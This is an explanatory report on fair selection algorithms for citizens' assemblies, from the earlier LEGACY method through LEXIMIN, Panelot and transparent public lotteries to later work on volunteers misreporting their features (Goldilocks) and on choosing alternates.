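# Fair selection algorithms for citizens' assemblies: LEXIMIN, Panelot and later work

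## How citizens' assemblies were selected before 2021

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected people who meet over several days or weekends, hear evidence, deliberate on a public question and make recommendations. Panels range from a few dozen to well over a hundred members. Choosing the members of a political body by lot is called sortition and goes back to Athens in the fifth century BC. The practice has returned in recent decades. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 40 organisations in over 25 countries administer assemblies.

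Citizens' assemblies usually only advise, but some have been influential. Ireland's constitution prohibited abortion through its Eighth Amendment, and in 2016 the government asked an assembly of 99 citizens to consider the matter. They met for five weekends and recommended repeal, according to Involve's *The Citizens’ Assembly Behind The Irish Abortion Referendum* (2018). A parliamentary committee then backed a referendum, and on 25 May 2018 voters removed the amendment by 66.4% to 33.6%, according to the Council of Europe. The assembly was not the only cause, since several tragic court cases had already put the government under pressure. An employee had recruited seven participants through personal connections instead of at random, and opponents of the recommendations used this to question whether the assembly was biased, as Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia note in *Mini-Public Selection* (2023).

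### From the population to the pool

Organisers cannot compel anyone to serve, as a court can compel a juror, and so they select in two stages. They first invite thousands of people at random. Those who accept form the pool, and a selection algorithm then draws the panel from the pool. (The "algorithm" may be a computer program or a routine with dice and a spreadsheet.)

Typically only 2–5% of the people invited accept. For Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly in 2020, the non-profit Sortition Foundation wrote to 30,000 households with an estimated 60,000 eligible residents. According to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), 1,715 of these residents, or about 2.9%, volunteered for the 110 seats.

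Some groups are more likely than others to volunteer when invited. In the British case, highly educated, older and urban people volunteered at higher rates. A German assembly on democracy had a response rate of 5.7%, and highly educated people were again overrepresented. University graduates made up 35% of its volunteers against a target of 18%, and people with only the basic secondary certificate made up 7% against a target of 30%, according to Bürgerrat Demokratie's *Losverfahren*.

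Organisers in the Nordic countries can sample invitees directly from central population registers, but in Germany and Italy the municipalities keep the registers, and an organiser has to petition each one separately. The German parliament's 2023 assembly on nutrition therefore limited itself to 84 of the country's 10,789 municipalities, which supplied 20,000 addresses for 160 seats. The Bundestag's *So funktioniert die Auslosung* (2023) explains how residents could still have equal chances. Within a class of similar municipalities, the chance of being selected was proportional to population, and every selected municipality got the same number of letters. A town twice as large was twice as likely to be selected, but each of its residents was half as likely to receive a letter if it was selected, so residents of both towns had the same overall chance.

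The method works poorly when a municipality is very small. Wawern, a village of 280 people, was drawn and allotted 217 letters, but many municipalities are reluctant to release more than about a tenth of their residents' addresses. In *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, Gölz, Maly and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that would send exactly 20,000 letters, contact at most 80 municipalities, cap the number of letters sent to each, and give every resident the same chance of an invitation. Until then, organisers had relaxed the first two conditions.

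One of their algorithms, GreedyEqual, starts from an equal share of letters for each municipality on the list. If a village cannot take that many, the algorithm cuts its share and raises its chance of being listed, so a village with half the letters gets twice the chance. Another, Buckets, sorts municipalities by size into groups and draws one from each group, so local officials know beforehand how many letters they might have to send. A third comes closest to any desired allocation but produces lotteries that are hard to explain to the public. All three could process the nutrition assembly's data on an ordinary computer, and the researchers plan to use them in future German assemblies. The algorithms equalise people's chances of being invited but do not control who accepts.

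### Quotas and unequal chances

A simple lottery among the volunteers would reproduce the pool's skew, so organisers impose quotas. A quota sets the minimum and maximum number of panel members with a given feature. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women. Organisers set quotas for gender, age, region, education and sometimes opinion on the topic. The ten assemblies in the 2021 study used between four and eight categories each.

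In this report, n is the number of people in the pool and k is the number of seats. A panel is a set of k pool members that satisfies all the quotas. A pool member's selection probability is their chance of being on the panel that the algorithm finally draws. These probabilities add up to k because every panel has k members, so if they were all equal, each would be k/n.

Quotas almost always prevent volunteers from having equal chances of selection. Suppose that 75 graduates and 25 non-graduates volunteer for 20 seats. A simple lottery would give everyone a 20% chance and would seat, on average, 15 graduates and five non-graduates. But if half the population has a degree, the organisers might reserve ten seats for each group. Each graduate would then have a 13.3% chance and each non-graduate a 40% chance. No algorithm can close this gap while meeting the quotas, because they fix the number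 of seats each group receives.

Looser quotas would narrow the gap between graduates' and non-graduates' chances of selection. If the organisers accepted 12 graduates and eight non-graduates, the chances would be 16% and 32% respectively, but the panel would lean towards graduates. The organisers therefore decide how much equality to give up for representation when they set the quotas.

With a single category, everyone within a group can at least have the same chance of selection. This is harder when categories overlap, because a volunteer may be a woman, under 30, a northerner and a non-graduate, and each of those features has its own limits. Organisers could in principle reserve seats for every combination of features (stratified sampling), but six or seven categories produce far more combinations than seats. Quotas on single features avoid this problem, but they do not determine which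 of a vast number of possible panels the algorithm should draw, or how often.

### How LEGACY filled the seats

Before 2021 the Sortition Foundation used a method that researchers later named LEGACY. It fills the seats one at a time. Before each pick it calculates the "need" of every feature, which is the number of people still required to reach the feature's lower quota divided by the number of people with that feature left in the pool. It then picks at random among the remaining volunteers who have the feature with the greatest need. Once a feature reaches its upper quota, the method removes everyone else with that feature from the pool. If it runs out of people or ends with a quota unmet, it starts again.

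In the example above, LEGACY begins with non-graduates because the need for them is 10/25 at the start, while the need for graduates is 10/75. It picks eight non-graduates before the need for graduates becomes greater.

The Belgian G1000 used a similar method but measured need as a difference instead of a ratio. Nexus, in Germany, picked uniformly from the pool and removed people as their features reached the upper limits. MASS LBP, in Canada, drew a labelled ball from one bin per category and looked for a volunteer who matched the combination. All of them built the panel person by person, using a rule of thumb to avoid being left with quotas they could not fill.

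Deciding whether a pool contains even one valid panel is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and under standard assumptions none exists. The proof in the supplement to the 2021 paper starts from a known hard puzzle, in which some sets must be chosen from a collection of three-element sets so that every element appears exactly once. Each set becomes a volunteer, each element in it becomes one of that volunteer's features, and the panel must have exactly one member with each feature. A valid panel is then a solution to the puzzle. Actual pools are seldom this difficult, and LEGACY usually found a panel. When none existed, it restarted until the user stopped it.

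A method designed to find any panel does not control which panel it finds. Every selection algorithm has a panel distribution, the probability of drawing each possible panel, which determines every volunteer's selection probability. In LEGACY, this distribution is a by-product of the sequence of picks, so nobody chose it or could work it out by reading the program.

Flanigan and colleagues constructed a case in which LEGACY gives one volunteer almost no chance of selection. A panel of 200 must include at least 99 women, 99 men, 99 liberals and 99 conservatives. The pool holds 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and one conservative woman. Drawing 100 women and 100 men at random would meet every quota and give each volunteer a 10% chance. LEGACY instead alternates between picking a liberal and picking a man, because it ranks those quotas as most urgent. The conservative woman is neither,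 so she cannot be chosen in the first 198 picks, and her chance of a seat is at most 0.2%. The case is artificial, but LEGACY also almost never chose some volunteers in real pools. The researchers give this as their reason for designing its successor, LEXIMIN, to raise the lowest selection probabilities first.

### Why equal chances, and which ones

Political theorists had long treated equal chances as central to sortition. Fredrik Engelstad called equality "[t]he strongest normative argument in favour of sortition". His 1989 account also lists representativeness, efficiency and protection against conflict and domination among the benefits of choosing by lot. Lyn Carson and Brian Martin defended equal probabilities as a form of equality of opportunity. Peter Stone argues from justice in distributing a scarce good. In his view, all citizens have an equal claim to public office, and since there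 is not enough of it for everyone, only a lottery with equal probabilities respects their claims.

These theorists mostly had in mind a lottery over the whole population in which everyone drawn accepts. When most people decline, "equal chances" could mean that everyone in the pool is equally likely to be selected, or that everyone in the population has the same end-to-end probability, which is the chance of being invited and then selected for the panel.

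A quota that looks unfair within the pool of volunteers can still give invited people from each group the same overall chance of a seat. Suppose the 100 volunteers in the example came from 1,000 invited graduates, of whom 7.5% accepted, and 1,000 invited non-graduates, of whom 2.5% accepted. An invited graduate then had a 7.5% chance of joining the pool and, once in it, a 13.3% chance of a seat, or 1% overall. An invited non-graduate had a 2.5% chance of joining the pool and then a 40% chance of a seat, which is also 1% overall.

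This is an attractive defence of quotas, but it works only for the groups that have a quota.

### What quotas cannot correct

A 2021 post on the blog Equality by Lot, *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations*, objected to the *Nature* paper that quotas can compensate for a skewed pool only if, within each quota group, willingness to volunteer is unrelated to people's considered opinions on the matter at hand. The blogger thought that assumption absurd and called quota-adjusted sampling "no more than cosmetics". A non-graduate who gives up several weekends to discuss climate policy may well differ from one who throws the letter away, but a quota on education treats the first as a stand-in for the second. The post proposed dropping quotas, drawing the members directly and leaving the seats of those who decline visibly empty. If one in three accepted, a 150-seat assembly would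 have 50 members present and 100 absent, and the organisers would have to explain why.

Paul Gölz conceded in a 2019 blog post on *No Stratification Without Representation* that self-selection "invalidates the strong representation guarantees of sortition". How much this matters in a given assembly is an empirical question, but organisers can reduce the damage by taking more characteristics of the volunteers into account. The Swiss assembly of 2025 considered political orientation and voting frequency as well as demographics. This largely corrected for the excess of regular voters in the pool, though the University of Zurich's *Composition* still records a slight shortage of people who seldom vote. Even when organisers measure a characteristic, they may have too few volunteers who have it. Climate Assembly UK's pool contained four people who were "not at all concerned" about climate change,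 when a proportional panel would have needed six or seven.

The 2020 paper by Flanigan and colleagues attempts a more thorough correction. In its model each person has a participation probability q, the chance of joining the pool if invited. The algorithm gives each volunteer a selection probability proportional to 1/q, so that someone from a reluctant group counts for more. With r invitations to a population of N people, the sum of 1/q over the pool should come to about r, since each person invited adds q × 1/q = 1 on average. A volunteer's selection probability is therefore about k/(qr). Multiply the three steps together:

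(r/N) × q × k/(qr) = k/N

The q cancels, so everyone has about the same end-to-end probability of selection, however reluctant they are to participate. By the theorem, this probability is at least k/N, minus an error that vanishes as the number of invitations grows relative to the panel and to the lowest participation probability. Groups without a quota, such as young women without degrees, would also get close to their proportional share of seats on average.

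Nobody observes q, the probability that a person accepts an invitation. The researchers estimated it by comparing Climate Assembly UK's volunteers with 1,915 respondents to the European Social Survey, assuming that each recorded feature independently affects a person's chance of accepting. They then simulated a population of 60 million. Their algorithm kept each person's overall probability of joining the panel close to k/N, the panel size divided by the population. Under the Sortition Foundation's existing method, these probabilities ranged from less than half of k/N to 1.3 times k/N. The simulation treated the estimated values of q as the true ones, so it tested the algorithm but not the estimates.

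The 2020 algorithm was not adopted, for reasons that Flanigan and colleagues gave in the supplement to their 2021 paper. Its fairness guarantee is meaningful only if people decide at random whether to volunteer, with probabilities that the algorithm knows. In practice, a machine-learning model would have to estimate these probabilities, and an error could sharply raise or lower someone's chance of selection for reasons that person could not check. Organisers also set tight quotas in advance, which the algorithm does not guarantee to meet. For a group entitled to 55 of Climate Assembly UK's 110 seats, the theorem guarantees only between about 22 and 88 seats. The panels the algorithm produced were much closer, within five seats of the proportional share for every group, but this result comes from a single pool.

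The blogger's objection still applies in part to the 2020 method. The method would correct for unmeasured differences if q captured everything that makes a person accept or decline, but the estimated q depends only on recorded features. Two volunteers with the same age, region and education therefore get the same value, however differently they feel about politics. No algorithm can correct for the absence of people who would never accept. In the *Nature* paper, the group, now joined by the Sortition Foundation's Brett Hennig, set the participation model aside. They took the pool and the quotas as organisers supply them and asked how close to equal the selection probabilities within that pool could be.

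## 2021: the LEXIMIN algorithm, Panelot and public lotteries

LEGACY and similar methods built a panel person by person, without controlling each volunteer's chance of selection. The algorithm by Flanigan and colleagues first computes a probability distribution over panels that makes the volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow, then draws one panel at random from that distribution.

An algorithm that starts from the fairest possible distribution is at least as fair as any other, including LEGACY. The final draw is easy, but finding the distribution is difficult.

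The answer also depends on what "fairest" means, because economists measure inequality in several ways. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Nash welfare is the product of everyone's shares. The researchers' method can optimise either of these, among others. They chose leximin for the program they gave to organisers. It makes the lowest selection probability as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

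In a small example from their supplement, five volunteers compete for three seats. Two seats are for the young volunteers (Alice, Ciara and Dan) and one is for the old volunteers (Bob and Ella). The panel must also include both sexes. Bob and Ella compete for a single seat, so they cannot both have more than a 50% chance. LEXIMIN gives each 50%, then holds those two values fixed and raises the others, which gives each young volunteer 66.7%. LEGACY can give Bob 66.7% and Ella only 33.3%, depending on how it breaks ties.

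LEXIMIN always gives volunteers with identical features the same chance. It also gives everyone who fits on at least one valid panel a chance of at least 1/n. Choosing one valid panel containing each such volunteer, then drawing one of those panels at random, would already give each of them at least that chance, and LEXIMIN's lowest probability cannot be worse. This is a weak guarantee, since an equal share would be k/n, but LEGACY gave some volunteers less than 1/n in several real pools.

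### Finding the distribution

A real pool contains far too many valid panels to list, but a short list is enough. Each panel can be written as a row of n numbers, where n is the number of volunteers in the pool, with a 1 for every volunteer on the panel and a 0 for everyone else. The volunteers' selection probabilities are then the average of these rows, weighted by the panels' probabilities. By Carathéodory's theorem, a result in geometry, any weighted average of points in n dimensions is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of those points. So for a pool of 250 people, some list of at most 251 panels achieves the fairest probabilities.

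The theorem guarantees that the list exists but does not identify the panels on it. Flanigan and colleagues find them by column generation, a technique that engineers commonly use for optimisation problems with too many variables to write down:

1. Start with a list of one or more valid panels.
2. Find the fairest distribution over the panels on the list.
3. Give each volunteer a weight that measures how much fairness would improve if that person's probability rose slightly.
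4. Search all valid panels, including those not on the list, for the one whose members have the greatest total weight.
5. If that total is greater than the total for the panels already in use, add the new panel and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Step 4 uses integer programming, which finds the best solution to a problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each volunteer's variable is 1 (on the panel) or 0 (off it), the variables must add up to k, and each quota sets limits on the sum over volunteers with a given feature. The problem is NP-hard, but commercial solvers handle pools of realistic size. If no valid panel exists, the solver detects this at once and the program suggests the smallest loosening of the quotas that would allow one. Organisers can also add other rules, such as a limit of one member per household.

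In a small example, an organiser must choose a panel of two from six volunteers. The panel must have one man and one woman, and also one graduate and one non-graduate. The volunteers are two male graduates (A1 and A2), two female non-graduates (E1 and E2), one male non-graduate (C) and one female graduate (D). Four valid panels pair an A with an E, and a fifth pairs C with D. If the organiser drew one of the five with equal chances, each A and each E would have a 40% chance of selection, but C and D would each have only a 20% chance.

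Suppose column generation starts with the panel A1+E1. The other four volunteers have no chance of selection yet, so they get all the weight, and the search might add A2+E2. Now only C and D have no chance, so they get all the weight, and the search adds C+D. The fairest distribution over these three panels gives each panel a probability of 1/3, so every volunteer has a 1/3 chance, which equals k/n. If the solver now gives every volunteer a weight of 1/6, all five valid panels have the same total weight, 1/3. No new panel can improve the distribution, so the algorithm stops without adding A1+E2 or A2+E1.

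When the stopping rule is met, the answer is the best possible. The weights add up to 1 and no valid panel has a total weight above 1/3, so the weighted average of the volunteers' probabilities is at most 1/3 under any distribution. The lowest probability cannot exceed that average. In a real pool, where the quotas prevent full equality, LEXIMIN then fixes the probabilities that cannot rise any further and repeats the process for the other volunteers.

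The fairest probabilities are unique, but different lists of panels can produce them. A1+E2, A2+E1 and C+D would have worked equally well. With the list found above, A1 and E1 are either both selected or both left out, although the quotas don't require it. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, count this as a drawback of column generation, because a short list can make one volunteer's selection depend on another's, and details of the software determine which list it produces.

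### Ten real panels

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY on data from ten real panels recruited by six organisations in Europe and North America. For each panel's pool of volunteers, they ran LEGACY 10,000 times to find the volunteer it selected least often, then another 10,000 times to estimate that person's chance of selection. The LEGACY figures below are therefore upper limits, with 99% confidence, while the LEXIMIN figures are exact.

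| Organiser | Pool (n) | Seats (k) | Equal share (k/n) | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN | LEXIMIN running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (largest of its five panels) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | ≤0.03% | 2.6% | 67 min |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | ≤0.03% | 2.4% | 7 min |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | ≤2.24% | 32.5% | 1 min |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | ≤14.9% | 20.0% | 1 s |

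LEGACY's lowest selection probability was close to zero in nine of the ten cases. The exception was the MASS LBP case, where the quotas ruled out few possible panels. LEXIMIN's lowest selection probability ranged from 26% to 65% of k/n, with a median of 49%. In the median case, 46% of the pool had a lower chance of selection under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

LEXIMIN lowered the Gini coefficient in every case, although it is not designed to minimise it. The reduction was negligible for the MASS LBP panel and between 5 and 16 percentage points for the others, with a median of 12. The largest reduction was from 59% to 43%, for a panel recruited by the American organisation of by for*. The researchers compare this to the gap between income inequality in Namibia and in the United States.

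A larger comparison by de Azevedo and Gölz also found that LEXIMIN made selection probabilities more equal than LEGACY did, though the improvement in the Gini coefficient was smaller than in the earlier comparison. Across 47 real cases, the lowest probability averaged 8.0% under LEXIMIN and 2.1% under LEGACY, and the Gini coefficient averaged 44% and 51% respectively. LEXIMIN did worse on the highest probability, which averaged 97.5%, compared with 87.6% under LEGACY, because it sets the highest probabilities last. Near-certain selection also makes it more tempting for people to give false answers about themselves.

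### Who had almost no chance under LEGACY

Flanigan and colleagues argue that low chances under LEGACY were unlikely to result from bad luck in which households were invited, because the volunteers it passed over tended to have features that were overrepresented in the pool. To measure this for each volunteer, the researchers divided each feature's share of the pool by its share of the panel under the quotas, and then multiplied the results. Someone with three features that are each twice as common in the pool as on the panel scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In all ten cases, volunteers with high scores tended to have low chances under LEGACY, and those with the highest scores were consistently among the least likely to be selected.

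These scores would change little from one mailing to the next. With thousands of random invitations, the number of volunteers with a given feature is fairly stable, so a person with many overrepresented features in one pool would probably have many in almost any other.

LEGACY in effect excluded the pool members it was least likely to select. Even if they volunteered more readily than others, this could not make up for their low chance of being selected from the pool. In the median case, the equal share k/n was more than 100 times LEGACY's lowest selection probability. To have an average overall chance of serving, a person with that probability would have to accept invitations 100 times as often as the average citizen, which at the usual response rates would mean accepting at least 200% of the time.

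The exclusion affected people with unusual combinations of many features; broader groups such as young women were not excluded in the same way. For the Sortition Foundation's 110-seat panel, the researchers compared the expected panel share of every pair of features with survey data on the British population. LEXIMIN and LEGACY were about equally accurate, and both missed some groups' population shares by more than 15 percentage points. The quotas mostly determined the panel shares of these groups. If half the seats go to women and a fifth to people under 30, either algorithm tends to give about a tenth to women under 30, whatever their share of the population. LEXIMIN is thus much fairer to individual volunteers, but in this case it did not make the panel noticeably more representative of the country.

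### Panelot and the spread of the algorithm

Organisers can run LEXIMIN either with the Sortition Foundation's open-source selection program, which they install on their own computers, or on the Panelot website. Procaccia (2021), in *Panelot is online*, announced Panelot on 4 June 2021 as a not-for-profit service whose name stands for "panel selection by lot". It is free, and the *Nature* paper's four academic authors built it with Gili Rusak of Stanford University, according to Harvard SEAS's *Can AI make democracy fairer?* (2021).

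Panelot users enter the volunteers' features, the number of seats and the quotas, for example between 47 and 53 women on a panel of 100. In the first step, "Compute a Civic Lottery", the site returns a list of valid panels with a probability for each. In the second, "Draw a Panel", it picks one. Because the steps are separate, an organiser can check each volunteer's chance of selection before the panel is drawn. LEXIMIN was the original method, and de Azevedo and Gölz plan to add MAXENTROPY as an alternative.

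Flanigan and colleagues report that the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels by June 2021, the month in which Procaccia announced the Panelot website. That figure does not measure use of Panelot. Writers often misreport how widely organisers have used the website. For example, People Powered's *Panelot random selection algorithm*, an entry in an online guide to participation tools, credits Panelot with over 40 assemblies worldwide.

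Five other organisations had adopted the algorithm by then: Cascadia and of by for* in the United States, the Danish Board of Technology, Nexus in Germany and Particitiz in Belgium. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) reports that the algorithm was later used to select the German parliament's assembly on nutrition. DemocracyNext's handbook for practitioners, *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, links to Panelot for the second stage of selection.

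There is no good recent total. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) still gives "at least 40". De Azevedo and Gölz call the algorithms "widely used" through both the program and the website but give no number. The Sortition Foundation recruited 29 panels in 2020 alone, so the true total is probably several times 40.

### Drawing the panel in public

A fair distribution does little for public trust if the draw takes place inside a computer, because onlookers cannot tell whether the program followed the probabilities or whether a particular volunteer had any chance at all. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) proposes that observers should be able to understand each person's chance of selection, and verify that the organisers select people with those chances, without having to reason in depth about probability.

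A uniform lottery meets this standard. In 2020, of by for* held one for a citizens' panel on COVID-19 in Michigan, with help from the LEXIMIN researchers. They converted LEXIMIN's distribution into 1,000 panels, including duplicates, and numbered them from 000 to 999. Lottery machines then drew the three digits of the winning number live, one ball at a time. Volunteers could look up online how many panels they were on. Someone on 47 of the 1,000 panels could see that their chance was 4.7% without understanding the algorithm.

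The conversion involves rounding. If LEXIMIN gives a panel a probability of 1.23%, the panel should have 12.3 of the 1,000 numbers, but it can only have a whole number. Rounding down to 12 slightly reduces the chances of everyone on that panel, and a volunteer who appears on many panels could lose a little each time. In the worst case, these losses might undo much of LEXIMIN's improvement for the people with the lowest chances.

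Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia proved that panel probabilities can be rounded to a lottery of m panels without changing anyone's chance of selection by more than k/m, where k is the number of people on each panel. The proof relies on the fact that rounding a panel's probability affects only the people on that panel.

This guarantee is weak for large panels. The Center for Climate Assemblies' panel had 75 seats, so with 1,000 numbered panels a volunteer's chance could move by up to 75/1,000, or 7.5 percentage points. LEXIMIN's lowest probability in that case was 2.4%, so the theorem does not rule out a chance of zero. A second theorem, which uses the number of distinct combinations of features in the pool, lowers the limit to 4.5 points, still above 2.4. The same problem arises for the Sortition Foundation's 110-seat panel. In the other nine of the eleven real cases the researchers studied,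 the lower of the two limits keeps everyone's chance above zero.

Organisers could tighten the guarantee by drawing a fourth ball, which would allow 10,000 panels. The simple limit for the 75-seat panel would then fall to 0.75 percentage points, well below 2.4%. Better mathematics could lower the limit only so far, because the researchers also constructed cases in which every uniform lottery shifts someone's probability by at least an amount proportional to √k/m.

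In practice, the losses were far smaller than the theorems allow. The researchers rounded the distributions for all eleven cases (the ten from the *Nature* paper and one from Australia's newDemocracy Foundation) to 1,000 panels each. When they used integer programming to protect the lowest selection probability, it fell by at most 0.21 percentage points. For the 75-seat panel, it fell by 0.2 points, from 2.4% to about 2.2%. Two faster rounding methods lowered the chances of that panel's least likely volunteers by 0.5 and 0.8 points. The 0.8-point drop is a third of their original chance, so the choice of method can matter to the people LEXIMIN is meant to protect.

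A public lottery covers only the last stage of selection. Onlookers can count the panels and watch the balls being drawn, but they cannot tell from this whether the published chances were the fairest available. A volunteer who appears on 990 of the 1,000 panels may be the only person who can fill a quota, or the organisers may have put them there. To find out, someone would have to rerun the optimisation on the volunteers' personal data. Flanigan and colleagues did not publish their ten datasets because the data might have identified panels or participants.

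## 2023 to 2026: false answers, dropouts and more random selection

Organisers rely on what volunteers tell them about their age, their education and sometimes their opinions, and they cannot verify all of it. A volunteer who appears on nearly every panel in a public lottery may therefore have lied to get there. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to work out how much a volunteer could gain from a false answer.

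Their simplest example is a ten-seat panel on climate policy, with two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change and eight for people who are more concerned. Of 100 volunteers, only four are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who answers honestly competes with 95 others for eight seats and has about an 8% chance of being selected. If that volunteer claims to be less concerned, they compete with four others for two seats, and their chance rises to 40%. Any algorithm that meets the quotas and treats people with the same answers alike gives these same chances, so organisers cannot remove the incentive to lie by changing the algorithm. Volunteers can easily guess which lie would help, since people who care little about the climate seldom volunteer to discuss it, and organisers cannot check whether volunteers report their opinions honestly.

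The researchers measure how much a group of liars could do three things: raise one of its own members' chance of selection (internal manipulability), lower the chance of someone outside the group (external manipulability), and take seats from one section of the population for another (composition manipulability). They assume the worst case, in which the liars know the algorithm and everyone else's answers and can claim any features.

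### A lie in a pool of twelve

A volunteer can gain much more by lying when categories overlap. Under the seat rules of the six-volunteer example, a panel of two needs one man and one woman, and also one graduate and one non-graduate. If the pool instead holds ten male graduates, one male non-graduate and one female graduate, a male graduate could serve only with a female non-graduate, and there are none. The only valid panel is the male non-graduate and the female graduate, so both are certain of a seat and the ten male graduates have no chance.

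Suppose one of the ten claims to be a female non-graduate. On paper he now forms a valid panel with any of the other nine, so he is on nine of the ten valid panels. If those nine panels have a total probability of x, the liar's chance of selection is x, the other nine male graduates get x/9 each, and the original pair get 1 − x each. LEXIMIN makes the lowest chance as high as possible, which happens when x/9 = 1 − x, so the liar gets 90% and everyone else 10%. Nash welfare is greatest when he gets 83.3%. Minimax, which makes the highest chance as low as possible, gives him 50% and the other nine 5.6% each.

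All three kinds of manipulation occur here. Under LEXIMIN, the liar's chance of selection rises from zero to 90%, while the woman's falls from 100% to 10%. Whenever the liar is selected, the panel actually consists of two male graduates.

Flanigan and colleagues prove that, in a pool of similar structure and any size, a single liar can go from no chance of selection to certain selection under either LEXIMIN or Nash welfare. A group of c liars can take c seats if c is less than half the panel size. Both objectives favor any increase in the lowest chances and do almost nothing to limit the highest. In the pool of twelve, raising the chance of each of the nine honest male graduates by one percentage point means raising the liar's chance by nine.

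A larger pool does not necessarily reduce the gain from lying under LEXIMIN. If every group in the pool of twelve is ten times larger and one male graduate tells the same lie, LEXIMIN gives him a 90.8% chance of selection, slightly more than before, while Minimax gives him 9.1%.

The researchers generalise this contrast with the Lp norms, a family of objectives that sum each volunteer's distance from the equal share k/n, raised to the power p. A larger p gives the biggest deviations more weight. The researchers prove that the gain from lying shrinks at least as fast as k/n^(1−1/p), up to a constant factor. For p = 2 this is k/√n, so quadrupling the pool halves the bound. As p grows, the rate approaches k/n, at which quadrupling the pool cuts the bound to a quarter. No algorithm of the type they study can improve on the k/n rate. In the limit only the largest deviation counts, which is nearly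 the same objective as Minimax.

These theorems concern a simplified problem in which the panel has to match the population only on average, and the final panel may miss a target by as many people as there are categories. Flanigan and colleagues expect roughly similar behaviour under strict quotas, but warn that the worst cases could be much worse.

They also simulated lying in eight real datasets, duplicating each pool until it held at least 100 volunteers per seat. A liar who changed only the most useful answer could still gain a lot under LEXIMIN and Nash welfare in the largest pools, whereas the gain under L2 and L∞ fell quickly as pools grew. Claiming the most underrepresented value in every category, which takes no knowledge of the algorithm, also worked well against LEXIMIN and Nash welfare, except in two datasets, where it hurt nearly everyone who tried it. Copying whichever existing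 combination of features had the highest chance of selection became less useful as the pool grew, because the liar was joining a larger group.

L2 and L∞ have a serious drawback. In all eight datasets, they gave at least one volunteer no chance of being selected, the kind of exclusion LEXIMIN was designed to end.

### Goldilocks

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, looked for an objective that would control both ends of the range. Theirs is called Goldilocks, and the algorithm makes the following sum as small as possible:

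highest chance / average chance + γ × average chance / lowest chance

The average chance is always k/n. The first term grows when someone's chance is far above this average, and the second grows when someone's chance is far below it. γ sets the weight of the second term, and the researchers mostly use γ = 1.

In the pool of twelve the average is 2/12, or 16.7%. As long as the liar has at least a 50% chance, the sum is 6x + 1.5/x, which is smallest at x = 50%. He therefore gets three times the average, and the other nine male graduates each get 5.6%, a third of the average. The quotas force this ninefold gap, and Goldilocks centres it on the average. Minimax gives the same answer here, but not in the pool of 120, where Goldilocks raises both the liar's chance, from 9.1% to 16.6%, and that of each honest male graduate, from 0.09% to 0.17%.

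Baharav and Flanigan prove that if many volunteers share each combination of features in a pool of n people, c liars can raise one liar's chance of selection under Goldilocks by at most an amount proportional to √c/n, while the lowest chance stays at least proportional to 1/(n√c). Under LEXIMIN, the gain can be proportional to c/n. If a fixed percentage of volunteers lie, the possible gain therefore shrinks under Goldilocks as the pool grows, but it need not shrink under LEXIMIN. Any algorithm that protects the lowest chances more strongly must, in the worst case, let liars gain more.

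The theorem requires every combination of features that occurs in the pool to be shared by more than k volunteers. Actual pools fall well short of this. In the eight pools from the earlier study, each combination was shared by 1.2 to 3.7 volunteers on average, for panels of 20 to 110 seats. The tests on real data are therefore better evidence for Goldilocks than the theorem is.

Baharav and Flanigan ran those tests on nine datasets. In four of them, the quotas force at least one person onto every panel, so the highest chance of selection is 100% with any algorithm. For the other five, the table gives the highest chance as a multiple of the best achievable value, which Minimax attains, and the lowest chance as a percentage of the best achievable value, which LEXIMIN attains.

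| Dataset | Highest chance, LEXIMIN | Highest chance, Goldilocks | Lowest chance, Goldilocks | Lowest chance, Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0× | 1.1× | 72% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.33× | 1.0× | 90% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.17× | 1.0× | 95% | 0% |
| 6 | 1.11× | 1.09× | 100% | 25% |
| 7 | 3.5× | 1.38× | 70% | 0% |

Goldilocks keeps the lowest chance of selection within 30% of the best achievable, and in dataset 7 its highest chance is less than half of LEXIMIN's. Converting its distributions into uniform lotteries over 1,000 panels barely changed either figure. De Azevedo and Gölz report that organisers have already used a smoothed version of Goldilocks for real assemblies.

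No one knows how often volunteers lie. Practitioners told Baharav and Flanigan that people who misreport usually act alone and tend to claim membership of marginalised groups, especially when the claim is hard to verify. If that is typical, the single liar in the examples above matters more than large conspiracies.

### Members who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and if people drop out in that time, the panel may no longer meet its quotas. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) compared dropout rates across 22 Canadian and three American assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out more often than others. Some organisers pick a whole second panel as alternates and others add seats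 for the groups they expect to lose, but both have to choose before they know who will drop out.

The algorithm by Assos and colleagues uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's probability of dropping out, simulates many possible sets of dropouts, and chooses the alternates who would best repair the quotas on average. If the algorithm counts only whether the repaired panel meets every quota, a tiny error in the estimates can ruin the result. For example, if one group never drops out and another occasionally does, estimates that swap the two lead the algorithm to choose all the alternates from the group that doesn't need them. If the algorithm instead adds up how far the panel strays from each quota, the extra deviation is at most proportional to the error in the estimates. On real data, this approach represented the population better than practitioners' rules of thumb, with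 fewer alternates.

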